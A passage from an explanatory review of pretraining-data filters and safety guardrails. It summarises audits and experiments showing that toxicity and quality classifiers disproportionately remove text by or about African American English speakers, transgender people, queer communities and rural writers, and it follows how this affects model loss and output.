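The choice of filter matters because filters flag different text. In the samples of Stranisci and Hardmeier, Perspective API flagged 459 sentences at a strict threshold of 0.8, profanity-check flagged 2,155 and the Dolma classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective API flagged, and the Dolma classifier flagged 77% of them. But profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Of the roughly 3,860 sentences that at least one of those two flagged, both flagged about a quarter.

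The word lists differ even in the subjects they flag. The C4 list's most frequent matches were sexual words such as "sex", "porn" and "nude". The most frequent matches for Hatebase, a list drawn from a database of hate-speech terms, were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white", so it evidently removes many sentences about history or marriage.

Detectors that flag similar shares of web pages can be flagging different kinds of content. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) tested three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million Common Crawl pages. The detectors flagged 4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4% of the pages. The researchers read some of the flagged pages and found that a word-based detector had picked up racial slurs, an older statistical classifier had also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of the sites flagged by a neural network trained on social media were pornography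 that mentioned violence against ethnic groups.

### Filters and guardrails on the same sentences

An audit from June 2026 compared pretraining filters with guardrails, the safety models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers during use. Guardrails aren't normally used to filter pretraining data, but a group that both kinds of system flag can be disadvantaged both in the training text and when someone asks the finished model a question. The audit covered four filters (the C4 word list, the Hatebase list, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT, a neural network for detecting abusive language) and three guardrails (Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard). All seven scored Common Crawl sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. The table gives the share flagged for six kinds of mention.

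| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 29.0% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 6.5% | 95.9% |
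| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 26.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 37.9% | 98.7% |

Four of the seven systems, the C4 list and the three guardrails, flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones, and mentions of women 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as mentions of men. The other three filters showed neither pattern. The Dolma classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. Hatebase also flagged transgender mentions less often, but it flagged mentions of Western Europeans about twice as often as mentions of people from other regions (15.1% against 7.5%). Biographies might explain that difference if "married to" is among Hatebase's most frequent matches here as well. These figures support the claim that the C4 list, which is mostly sexual words, and the three guardrails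 over-flag transgender people, but not the claim that pretraining filters in general do.

Even the narrower statement needs a qualification, because the June audit's percentages are far too high to describe ordinary web text. The C4 list flagged nearly half of the audit's sentences about men, but never more than 4.2% of the mentions of any group in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples. The audit's rates come from a pool made up largely of sentences that some filter had already flagged, which can create a disparity where there is none.

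Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a word list flags 30 from each, so it treats the groups alike. Other filters flag 10 more sentences about group A and 30 more about group B. A researcher who keeps only the flagged sentences will find that the word list flagged 30 of 40 for group A (75%) and 30 of 60 for group B (50%). The ratio of 1.5 is about what the audit found for the C4 list, but here it comes entirely from the other filters.

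The guardrails did not select the pool, so the calculation doesn't apply to them directly, but the way the pool was selected could still skew their results. If a sexual word list accounts for most of the transgender sentences in the pool, those sentences will be more sexual on average than the cisgender ones, and a guardrail that reacted only to sexual content would flag more of them. I expect some real over-flagging would remain, given how classifiers learn to treat identity terms, but the audit can't show how much. Template sentences like those Dixon and colleagues used, which change only the group, would measure it much better.

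### Why nearly every Central American mention was flagged

In the audit, the C4 list flagged 99.3% of the mentions of Central America, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%. The other columns make it unlikely that extreme prejudice against Central Americans explains these rates.

The C4 list flags a sentence only if it contains a listed word, and nationalities aren't on the list. Practically all of these sentences must therefore have contained a sexual word or a slur. Sexual words are the more likely explanation, because slurs would probably also have triggered Hatebase and HateBERT, which flagged only 0.2% and 0.4% of the same sentences. Sexual text would also explain why the guardrails reacted so strongly. The audit's pool did contain advertisements for escorts and webcam sex, and such sites often copy one text across many pages, changing only the place or nationality. A few of these templates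 could produce the whole result. Mentions of Eastern Asia show a weaker version of the pattern, with 82.2% flagged by the C4 list and 3.0% by Hatebase.

This is an inference from the pattern of flags. Someone could check it by counting how many websites the sentences came from, or by replacing "Guatemalan" with "Danish" and scoring the sentences again. Without such a check, the figure is better evidence about which sentences entered the pool than about how raters treat Central Americans.

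The same rows also show the minimum rate at which systems disagree. The C4 list and the Dolma classifier flag 99.3% and 8.1% of sentences that mention Central Americans, respectively, so they must disagree on at least 91% of them. Guardrails also disagree with each other. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard gave different verdicts on at least 22% of cisgender mentions.

### What people would have kept

Two student annotators also judged 500 of the audit's sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, so about nine in ten flags appear to have been wrong.

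The Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts that the annotators wanted to keep because it gave health information. Practical information was their most common reason for keeping a sentence (76 cases), followed by political viewpoints (54). All three guardrails flagged a partisan complaint about immigration and voter registration that none of the filters had flagged.

Whether other flags are correct depends on what a developer wants. The annotators kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, partly because deleting it might leave sex workers unrepresented, but rejected one for webcam sex because it objectified them. A developer who wanted no sexual advertising would count both flags as correct. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which is about what one would expect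 for such an open question.

Dodge and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting any sexual or offensive page as a reasonable removal, and found 22% and 36% of their sampled pages harmless. The two studies looked at different text, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but much of the difference probably comes from how each defined a mistake. Both studies' numbers are shares of the flagged text, not false positive rates.

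### What the raters miss

Raters that over-flag harmless text can still miss much of the toxic text. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled 491 web pages as safe, toxic or "topical", meaning that a page discusses something harmful without promoting it. Perspective API found only 51% of the toxic pages, even though the researchers split each page into short pieces and used the highest score. Of the pages it flagged, 80% were toxic.

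Some of those misses occurred because the researchers' toxic category includes health misinformation and guides to fraud, which Perspective API was never built to find. But it also missed 45% of the harmful texts in a public collection of short texts limited to sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. HateBERT did worse on web pages, finding 29% of the toxic ones even at a threshold of 0.05. A prompted GPT-4o labeled the pages in that test, so the figure measures agreement with another rater.

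Mendu and colleagues used the same prompt to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb.

| Share of pages labelled toxic | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

C4 has far fewer sexual pages than the raw crawl, as expected from its word list, but its share of hateful or violent pages is no smaller. The comparison is rough. The three samples contain different pages, other cleaning steps change the mix, and the prompt found only 61% of the pages that experts had labelled hateful or violent. It also tended to label news reports about hatred as hateful. Still, there is no sign that the word list, which removed many pages about gay and lesbian people, did much to reduce hate speech.

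Quality filters don't make up for it either. Luccioni and Viviano ranked pages by how closely they resembled Wikipedia, a common measure of quality. The top third contained much less pornography than the bottom third, but one of their hate-speech detectors flagged 5.8% of pages in the top third and 5.7% in the bottom. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, a quality filter modelled on pages that Reddit users had recommended kept 69% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences.

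Hate without slurs is especially hard to catch. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries, using existing hate-speech datasets instead of web pages. All five missed a good deal of implicit hate, such as a claim that people's worth depends on the melanin in their skin, which names no group and contains no rude word. They also over-flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech. The services often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate, and a rater that does this will tend to flag objections to racism and miss carefully worded racism.

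## Quality scores and the writing they rank low

Quality filters can remove far more text than harm filters do. The C4 word list removed about 8% of pages. Penedo and colleagues used their educational classifier to filter FineWeb into FineWeb-Edu, keeping 1.3 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens and dropping the other 91%. The dropped text had scored below 3 out of 5 for educational value, but nobody had judged it harmful or badly written.

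### How developers build a quality classifier

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method, versions of which went into GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM:

1. The developers choose a reference set, a fairly small collection of text they consider good, such as Wikipedia, books or chatbot answers.
2. They take equal numbers of documents from the reference set and from an ordinary web crawl, and convert each document into a list of numbers that summarises it.
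3. They train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. For any document, it gives a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the document is to come from the reference set.
4. They score the crawl and keep the top share.

If the classifier were perfect, the score would be

r / (r + w)

where r is how common that kind of document is in the reference set and w is how common it is on the web. Here is an invented example with an encyclopedia as the reference set.

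| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of web | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a scientific idea | 5% | 1% | 0.83 |
| Poem | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.50 |
| Recipe with a family story | 0.2% | 2% | 0.09 |

The recipe scores badly, whatever its quality, because encyclopedias contain few family stories and the web contains many. The poem gets a middling score, but a developer who keeps only the top tenth of pages will probably discard it too. The same applies to dialects. If AAE is ten times rarer in the reference set than on the web, that alone lowers an AAE page's score to about 0.09. A few AAE documents in the reference set won't prevent this. To score above 0.5, AAE would need a larger share of the reference set than of the web.

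FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on scores that Llama gave to sample pages rather than on a reference set, but it still ranks a page by how much it resembles the pages that scored well.

### What the scores pick up

Developers filter this way because it improves test results. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of the same size on 350 billion tokens each, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu. Training on FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. They chose the cutoff of 3 because it gave the best balance between scores on knowledge tests and scores on other tests.

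It is less clear that the scores measure general quality. Nait Saada and colleagues used five different reference sets to select the top-scoring slices of a web crawl, then trained small models on them. With four of the five sets, accuracy on the easier ARC questions generally rose as the slice got smaller. But with two of them, models trained on the smallest slices predicted the reference set itself worse than a model trained on the whole crawl did.

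The formula explains this result. A document scores well if it both resembles the reference set and differs from the ordinary web, so the classifier gives low scores even to the parts of the reference set that look like ordinary web pages. Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing one reference set into tenths by score and measuring the loss on each. Loss is how badly a model predicts a text. As they filtered the crawl more strictly, the loss kept falling on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth.

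Nait Saada and colleagues also asked whether training on high-scoring text helps a model with low-scoring text, as it should if the scores measure something like cleanliness. For comparison, they scrambled the words of some documents. Models trained on less scrambled text usually predicted heavily scrambled collections better than models trained on those collections did. Quality scores produced no such ordering, and they conclude that the scores are closer to a measure of style or subject. They didn't test dialects, but the result weakens one argument for strict filtering, that a model trained on "better" text will handle everyone's writing better.

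### School newspapers

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested whose writing a quality filter prefers. They rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description, using a reference set of Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they are all the same kind of writing, and the researchers could match each school's location to census data.

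An article's subject had the largest effect on its score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

The effects of place were smaller. With the other factors held constant, a newspaper in a wholly rural county scored 6.9 points lower than one in a wholly urban county. Scores rose by 1 point with each doubling of local home values, and by 1 point with each increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. When these differences are combined, the model predicts that a newspaper from a school in a city where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees would score nearly 13 points higher than one from a school of equal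 size in the countryside where homes cost $100,000 and 15% do.

Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a newspaper's location is a poor guide to its score. The schools also weren't a random sample, since they all used the same website template. The census figures describe neighbourhoods, not the students who wrote the articles. The study is good evidence that, on average, the filter modestly favours wealthier, urban and better-educated areas.

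This might be defensible if students in richer areas wrote better and the filter recognised it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore compared its scores with other standards of quality, and found little agreement:

- Articles from news sites that fact-checkers rated as reliable scored no higher than articles from sites rated unreliable.
- On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores barely followed the examiners' marks (correlation 0.12). The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 69 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that invites personal stories.
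- Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels. They also scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

### The people behind the websites

School newspapers are a tiny part of the web. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covered much more of it, using 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page. The researchers used software to extract what the owners said about their interests, occupations and locations, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Five of the filters were quality classifiers or similar models, one was a set of rules about form, and four identified English.

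They applied two cutoffs to each quality classifier's scores, one removing the bottom 10% of pages and the other keeping only the top 10%. If a classifier's scores were unrelated to occupation, it would remove 10% of every occupation's pages at the first cutoff and keep 10% at the second. The table shows some of the largest departures from these rates.

| Reference set | Kept at the strict cutoff | Removed at the lenient cutoff |
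|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-recommended pages | News correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Reddit-recommended pages only | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia only | Sopranos, 33% | Wedding planners, 21% |

Each classifier gives higher scores to pages by people who write about the topics common in its reference set. Reddit users recommend many pages about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles on classical music. Filtering with the Wikipedia classifier also removed 19% of the pages of people who described themselves as "mama". Lucy and colleagues found a small but statistically significant tendency for pages linked to less prestigious occupations to score lower on all five quality models.

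Developers probably want some of these removals. Home inspectors and estate agents use their websites to advertise, and beyond a certain number, more pages offering a free quote add little to the training data. But a quilter's instructions and a mother's blog also score low, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them from the advertisements.

Other results suggest that filters do not simply favour the powerful. Every filter preferred pages by individuals to pages by organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can pay for editing. Nearly all the filters still preferred individuals when the researchers compared pages on the same topic. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

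The filters that identify English showed the most consistent geographical gap. One, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Pages associated with Asia scored lowest on all four English filters, even after the researchers controlled for topic and length. In some cases the software misclassified English as another language because of local names and products. In others the page contained two languages, but the software treated it as having only one. The study started from pages that had already passed an English test, so it can't measure the full size of this problem.

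*AboutMe* doesn't cover race or gender, because people seldom state them on "about me" pages. To study how quality filters treat African American English, researchers have had to use the dialect model that Blodgett and colleagues built from tweets.

### How much AAE is left in the corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran that model on 12 open pretraining corpora and counted the documents for which AAE was the most likely label.

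| Corpus | Documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama (first version) | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 is a lightly filtered pool from which developers are meant to make their own selection. Its share of AAE documents was estimated from a sample and could be off by 0.09 percentage points either way. FineWeb-Edu is at the other extreme, with 15,907 AAE documents out of 1.8 billion. Deas and colleagues treat it as a baseline because it was never meant to contain everyday language. The lowest share they report among the other datasets is 0.007%.

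The most informative comparison is between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, because an educational classifier selected the second from the first. If its scores had not depended on dialect or anything correlated with it, FineWeb-Edu would contain roughly 500,000 documents labeled AAE, but it contains about 3% of that number.

Many of the dialect model's labels are wrong, so the classifier didn't necessarily remove 97% of the AAE it should have kept. Deas and colleagues asked three native AAE speakers with a background in linguistics to read 1,054 texts from C4, most of which the dialect model had labelled AAE with high confidence.

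| Dialect model's probability of AAE | Texts in which annotators found AAE features |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 23.0% |

The annotators agreed with the model less often as its confidence rose. Many of the documents wrongly labelled as AAE were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. A filter that removes keyword spam will therefore lower a corpus's measured AAE share without removing any AAE. Some of the drop from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu must come from removing such spam, but nobody has measured how much.

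Penedo and colleagues tested their FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models on text from many sources. The FineWeb model was generally better at predicting AAE tweets, Reddit posts and posts from extremist forums such as Gab, while the FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code. Since the models had the same size and amount of training, the difference comes from the selection of text. The quality filter apparently made the model worse at predicting AAE, as well as making the AAE label rarer in its corpus, though it seems to have affected informal writing in general.

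### Sixteen filters on AAE

Deas and colleagues also directly tested how 16 quality, language and toxicity filters score AAE and White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. They took equal numbers of documents in each variety from RedPajama-v2, using only documents that the dialect model rated at least 80% likely to be in that variety. Thirteen of the filters gave White Mainstream English the higher average score, so they were more likely to keep it.

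The result is broad, but the human judgments weaken it. In C4, the annotators found AAE features in fewer than a third of the texts above the 80% mark. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" documents in the test were not AAE, and the filters may have been marking down keyword lists. The AAE documents were also about a third shorter on average. Length raised scores in both Gururangan's and Lucy's studies, so it could explain part of the gap. An average also doesn't show how many AAE documents would fall below a particular cutoff.

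Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as their reference set, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains very little AAE. The documents' subject matter may explain this. Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia classifier kept 21% of pages about music and bands at the strict cutoff, twice the average. If many of the documents labelled AAE are about rappers, a Wikipedia classifier might score them highly because of their topic.

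Wikipedia isn't a reliable remedy. Most of the other filters that used it, usually mixed with other sources, still ranked AAE lower. One of the two exceptions appears to be the classifier used for the first RedPajama corpus, but only 0.007% of that corpus is labeled AAE.

A second experiment avoided the problem of wrong labels by using known sources: transcripts of recorded conversations with AAE speakers, hip hop lyrics, and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations higher than the lyrics or the tweets. But few such transcripts exist online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the amount of AAE in a corpus more than filtering does. RedPajama-v2 supports this suggestion, since it is only lightly filtered and AAE still makes up less than 0.3% of its documents. Both causes can contribute, however, and a filter that halves a variety does more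 damage when that variety starts at 0.1% of the pool than when it is common.

Weaker filtering wouldn't necessarily give a model good examples of AAE either. Annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-generated, and others came from company accounts imitating the dialect. About 12% of the C4 documents labelled AAE shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. The annotators also judged that a quarter of the AAE texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with each other no more than chance would predict, so that figure mostly reflects individual opinion.

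### Queer slang, toxicity and quality

*SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang by Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, lets researchers compare toxicity and quality scores on the same sentences. It contains 3,405 sentences from Reddit, podcasts and film subtitles that use more than 500 slang terms, such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly). Annotators judged every sentence harmless, and 33 volunteers checked part of the collection, so any sentence that a toxicity classifier flags is a false positive.

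At a threshold of 0.5, the Dolma toxicity classifier flagged 7.81% of the sentences. A version of HateBERT trained to catch hate without slurs flagged 31.16%. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some examples of "throw shade" and "drag family" scored just as high. Much of this vocabulary comes from African American and Latine drag communities.

Dolma's classifier leaves most queer slang unflagged partly because it flags few sentences of any kind. On a separate set of 790 sentences, half of them harmful, it found only 29% of the harmful ones, while HateBERT found 80%, so its lower false positive rate doesn't make it the better classifier. Without a matching set of harmless sentences in standard English, the two false positive rates also don't show how much of the error is specific to slang.

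Veloso and colleagues then measured how well language models predict these sentences. They used DataDecide, a collection of small models trained on 25 corpora, and calculated bits per byte, a form of loss that allows fair comparison between texts and for which lower is again better. The models did worse on slang from African American and Latine communities than on slang with no specified ethnic origin, whichever corpus they were trained on. They also did worse on drag and non-binary slang.

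To see whether filters might be responsible, Veloso and colleagues took the model trained on Dolma and compared its bits per byte for each slang term with the scores that Dolma's own filters gave to sentences containing the term. Toxicity scores had no significant relation to how well the model predicted a term. Quality scores did, and the correlation was negative: the lower the quality score, the higher the bits per byte. The model was therefore worse at the slang that the quality filter ranked low. (The paper's explanation has this backwards at one point, where it says that filtering out low-quality examples leads to lower bits per byte.)

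Veloso and colleagues tentatively take this to suggest that quality filters remove more queer slang than toxicity filters do. But a correlation across terms can arise without any filtering, because a short, informal sentence full of rare words will probably get a low quality score and will also be hard for almost any model to predict.

Comparing corpora avoids that problem because the sentences stay the same. Models trained on mixes that included Common Crawl text generally predicted the slang better than models trained on mixes that included FineWeb, although such mixes differ in more than their filters. But across the 25 corpora, models that predicted the slang better tended to score slightly worse on WinoQueer, a test of stereotypes about queer people (correlation −0.34, p = 0.09). That could be chance, or it could mean that much of the web text containing queer slang is hostile or written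 by outsiders. When Veloso and colleagues trained one model further on their own harmless sentences, it improved on both measures.

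## What a model loses when flagged text is removed

Audits of corpora can't show whether the missing text affects the trained model. A model might learn AAE well enough from the few pages a filter leaves in, or do badly on it whatever the developers remove. The best test is to train the same model several times and change only the training documents. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues did this at the AI laboratory DeepMind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). Their models had 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). That is small by today's standards, but the experiment is still the most direct evidence of how a toxicity filter affects different groups.

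### Four versions of one model

Welbl and colleagues scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API. They trained one standard model on the whole corpus and three others only on documents that scored at most 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, respectively. All four models had the same design and number of training steps, but the filtered models trained on a narrower range of text.

The table shows each model's loss on three kinds of text and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of how well a model uses the earlier part of a long passage. The last row is for a model about a third the size of the others, trained on all of C4.

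| Training text | Documents kept | Loss on documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss on documents scoring 0.5 or more | Loss on Wikipedia articles | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% |
| All of C4, smaller model | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% |

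Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct token, averaged over the text. Across all of C4, the standard model had a loss of 2.37. The model with the strictest filter roughly matched the smaller model's loss of 2.62, so by this measure the filter raised loss about as much as shrinking the model by two thirds. On the least toxic documents, the strictest filter raised loss by 0.17, so the model gave a typical correct token about 84% of the probability that the standard model gave it. On the most toxic documents, loss rose by 0.9, and the figure was only about 41%.

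Even by Perspective's own scores, these filters removed far more than the toxic text a developer may want the model to be bad at predicting. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, and the strictest filter removed 78% of the corpus, so more than 99% of the removed documents scored below 0.5. For moderating comments, Welbl and colleagues consider a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 advisable. Their results come from much harsher filtering than the 5% cut used for Apertus. However, their standard model was also trained on filtered text, because C4's word list had already removed millions of pages.

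### Which groups' text suffered most

Welbl and colleagues calculated a loss gap, which is the filtered model's loss on a text minus the standard model's loss on the same text. Comparing one model's losses across groups would be misleading, because some texts are harder for any model to predict. The researchers calculated the gap for Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds, and for tweets that the dialect model of Blodgett and colleagues rated at least 80% likely to be in AAE or in white-aligned English.

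| Texts compared | Standard model's loss | Larger rise after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Female actors / male actors | 3.414 / 3.412 | Female actors |
| Hispanic Americans / European Americans | 3.46 / 3.68 | Hispanic Americans |
| AAE tweets / white-aligned tweets | 5.53 / 4.77 | AAE tweets |

Filtering raised the loss for every group, but more for the marginalised ones. The paper shows the gaps in a bar chart without giving the numbers, so their exact sizes are unclear.

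The first two rows show new disparities. The standard model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, and of the four ethnic groups, it predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans best. After filtering, loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans. The unfiltered corpus can't explain these disparities, since the standard model was trained on it and didn't have them.

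Filtering worsened an existing disparity for AAE. Even the standard model, trained on unfiltered text, gave a typical correct token in an AAE tweet less than half the probability it gave one in a white-aligned tweet. Welbl and colleagues think this is probably because so little of C4 is in AAE. They call the increase after filtering "amplification", meaning that the disparity was larger than in the standard model. They did not test whether it was also larger than the disparity in Perspective's scores.

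The AAE result is harder to interpret than the others because the researchers did not limit the tweets to harmless ones. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned ones. Filtered models get much worse at high-scoring text of any kind, so a larger loss gap for AAE was expected. The experiment can't separate the intended effect of filtering out toxic text from damage caused by false positives. The gender and ethnicity results are better evidence of unintended harm because they come from Wikipedia sentences about actors, which are seldom abusive.

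### Why a small loss gap proves little

A large loss gap is evidence of bias, but Welbl and colleagues warn that a small one is not evidence of fairness. They prove this for a filter on a model's output. Suppose the model writes a draft and a classifier checks it. If the classifier approves, the system prints the draft. Otherwise it usually discards the draft and asks for another, but with a very small probability ε it prints the draft anyway. The probability that the system prints a particular text x is then

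p(x) × c(x) / Z

where p(x) is the probability that the model writes x, c(x) is the probability that the system accepts it (either 1 or ε), and Z is the share of all drafts that the system accepts. Since Z is at most 1, dividing by it can't make the result smaller. Since c(x) is at least ε, the new probability must be at least ε × p(x). For a text of n tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by no more than

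−ln(ε) / n

If a classifier rejected every text about a female actor, and ε were one in 100 million, the system would almost never print anything about female actors. Yet loss on a 100-token passage about one would rise by at most 18.4 / 100, or 0.18 per token. On a 500-token passage, the limit is 0.04. The increase is small because the rejection lowers the passage's probability only once, and the loss averages that penalty over all the tokens.

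The limit applies only to output filters. Welbl and colleagues argue that training filters carry a similar risk, because a model that learned a filtered corpus perfectly would write the same texts as one that learned the full corpus perfectly and then had its output filtered. No model learns perfectly, so their argument is a reason for caution but doesn't set a numerical limit for training filters. It suggests that loss gaps may understate how a filter has changed the model's writing, and that researchers need to examine the writing too.

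### What the filtered models wrote

The filters made the models less toxic. Welbl and colleagues gave each model 100,000 openings of web sentences, had it write 25 continuations of each, and scored these for toxicity with Perspective. The standard model produced at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 for 44% of harmless openings, and the strictest filter reduced this to 17%. For toxic openings, the figure fell from 87% to 41%. Human raters also judged the filtered models' output less toxic.

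Choosing among a model's drafts was more effective than removing training text. When a second classifier picked from up to four drafts by the unmodified standard model, the figures were 5% and 31%. This method needs no retraining and removes nothing from the corpus, but it makes each answer slower to produce.

As the models became less toxic, Perspective's high scores became less reliable. At least three people rated each text in a sample of continuations. For models that had undergone strong detoxification (any treatment meant to make a model less toxic), the raters judged most of the continuations with high Perspective scores harmless. A passage about an India pale ale and another about salmon each scored 0.90.

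Some of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose a rater flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones, and a model writes 1,000 texts.

| | Standard model | Detoxified model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 100 | 10 |
| Toxic texts flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 18 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 18% | 71% |

In this invented example the rater is as accurate as before, but it has much less toxic text to find.

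A larger share of the text that was still flagged also contained identity terms. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest filter. For "Muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The filtered model produced fewer high-scoring texts overall, and those that remained more often contained a word that Perspective tends to score highly, so it did not necessarily write about gay people more often. In a rough check of 50 such continuations, one of the researchers judged 32% to be false positives and 34% toxic, and was unsure about the rest.

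This is a problem for a developer who uses Perspective both to filter the corpus and to judge the resulting model. Each stricter filter will seem to help because the scores keep falling, but at some point they may be falling mainly because the model has stopped mentioning certain groups.

The most encouraging result for filtering comes from AAE prompts. Welbl and colleagues prompted models with tweets in both dialects and scored the continuations with Perspective. People then rated 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic).

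| Measure | Model | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective: chance of at least one toxic continuation | Standard | 72% | 59% |
| | Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 14% |
| Average human rating | Standard | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| | Threshold 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored both models' text as more toxic after AAE prompts. The human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects for either model, so much of the gap in the first two rows may come from Perspective. The human ratings also suggest that people who write to the model in AAE would get less toxic replies from the filtered version. But the samples were small. The drop from 0.11 to 0.02 is slightly less than two standard errors, and the difference between 0.02 and 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

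Ordinary checks of writing quality would not have revealed the loss gaps. Annotators rated the strictest model's continuations almost as comprehensible as the standard model's (0.97 against 0.98, where 1 is best) and almost as consistent with the prompt (0.90 against 0.92). A model can write fluent English on most subjects even though it has become worse at predicting text by or about particular groups.

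### Detoxifying a finished model

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, studied methods that developers apply after pretraining. They removed nothing from the original corpus, so their results are only indirect evidence about pretraining filters. But their more carefully chosen test texts help with the question the AAE tweets left open.

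They used GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model, and a public set of forum comments that people had labelled for toxicity. They tested four methods:

- DAPT continues the model's training on comments labelled as non-toxic.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes.
- GeDi combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on the labelled data.
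- Output filtering has the model write ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

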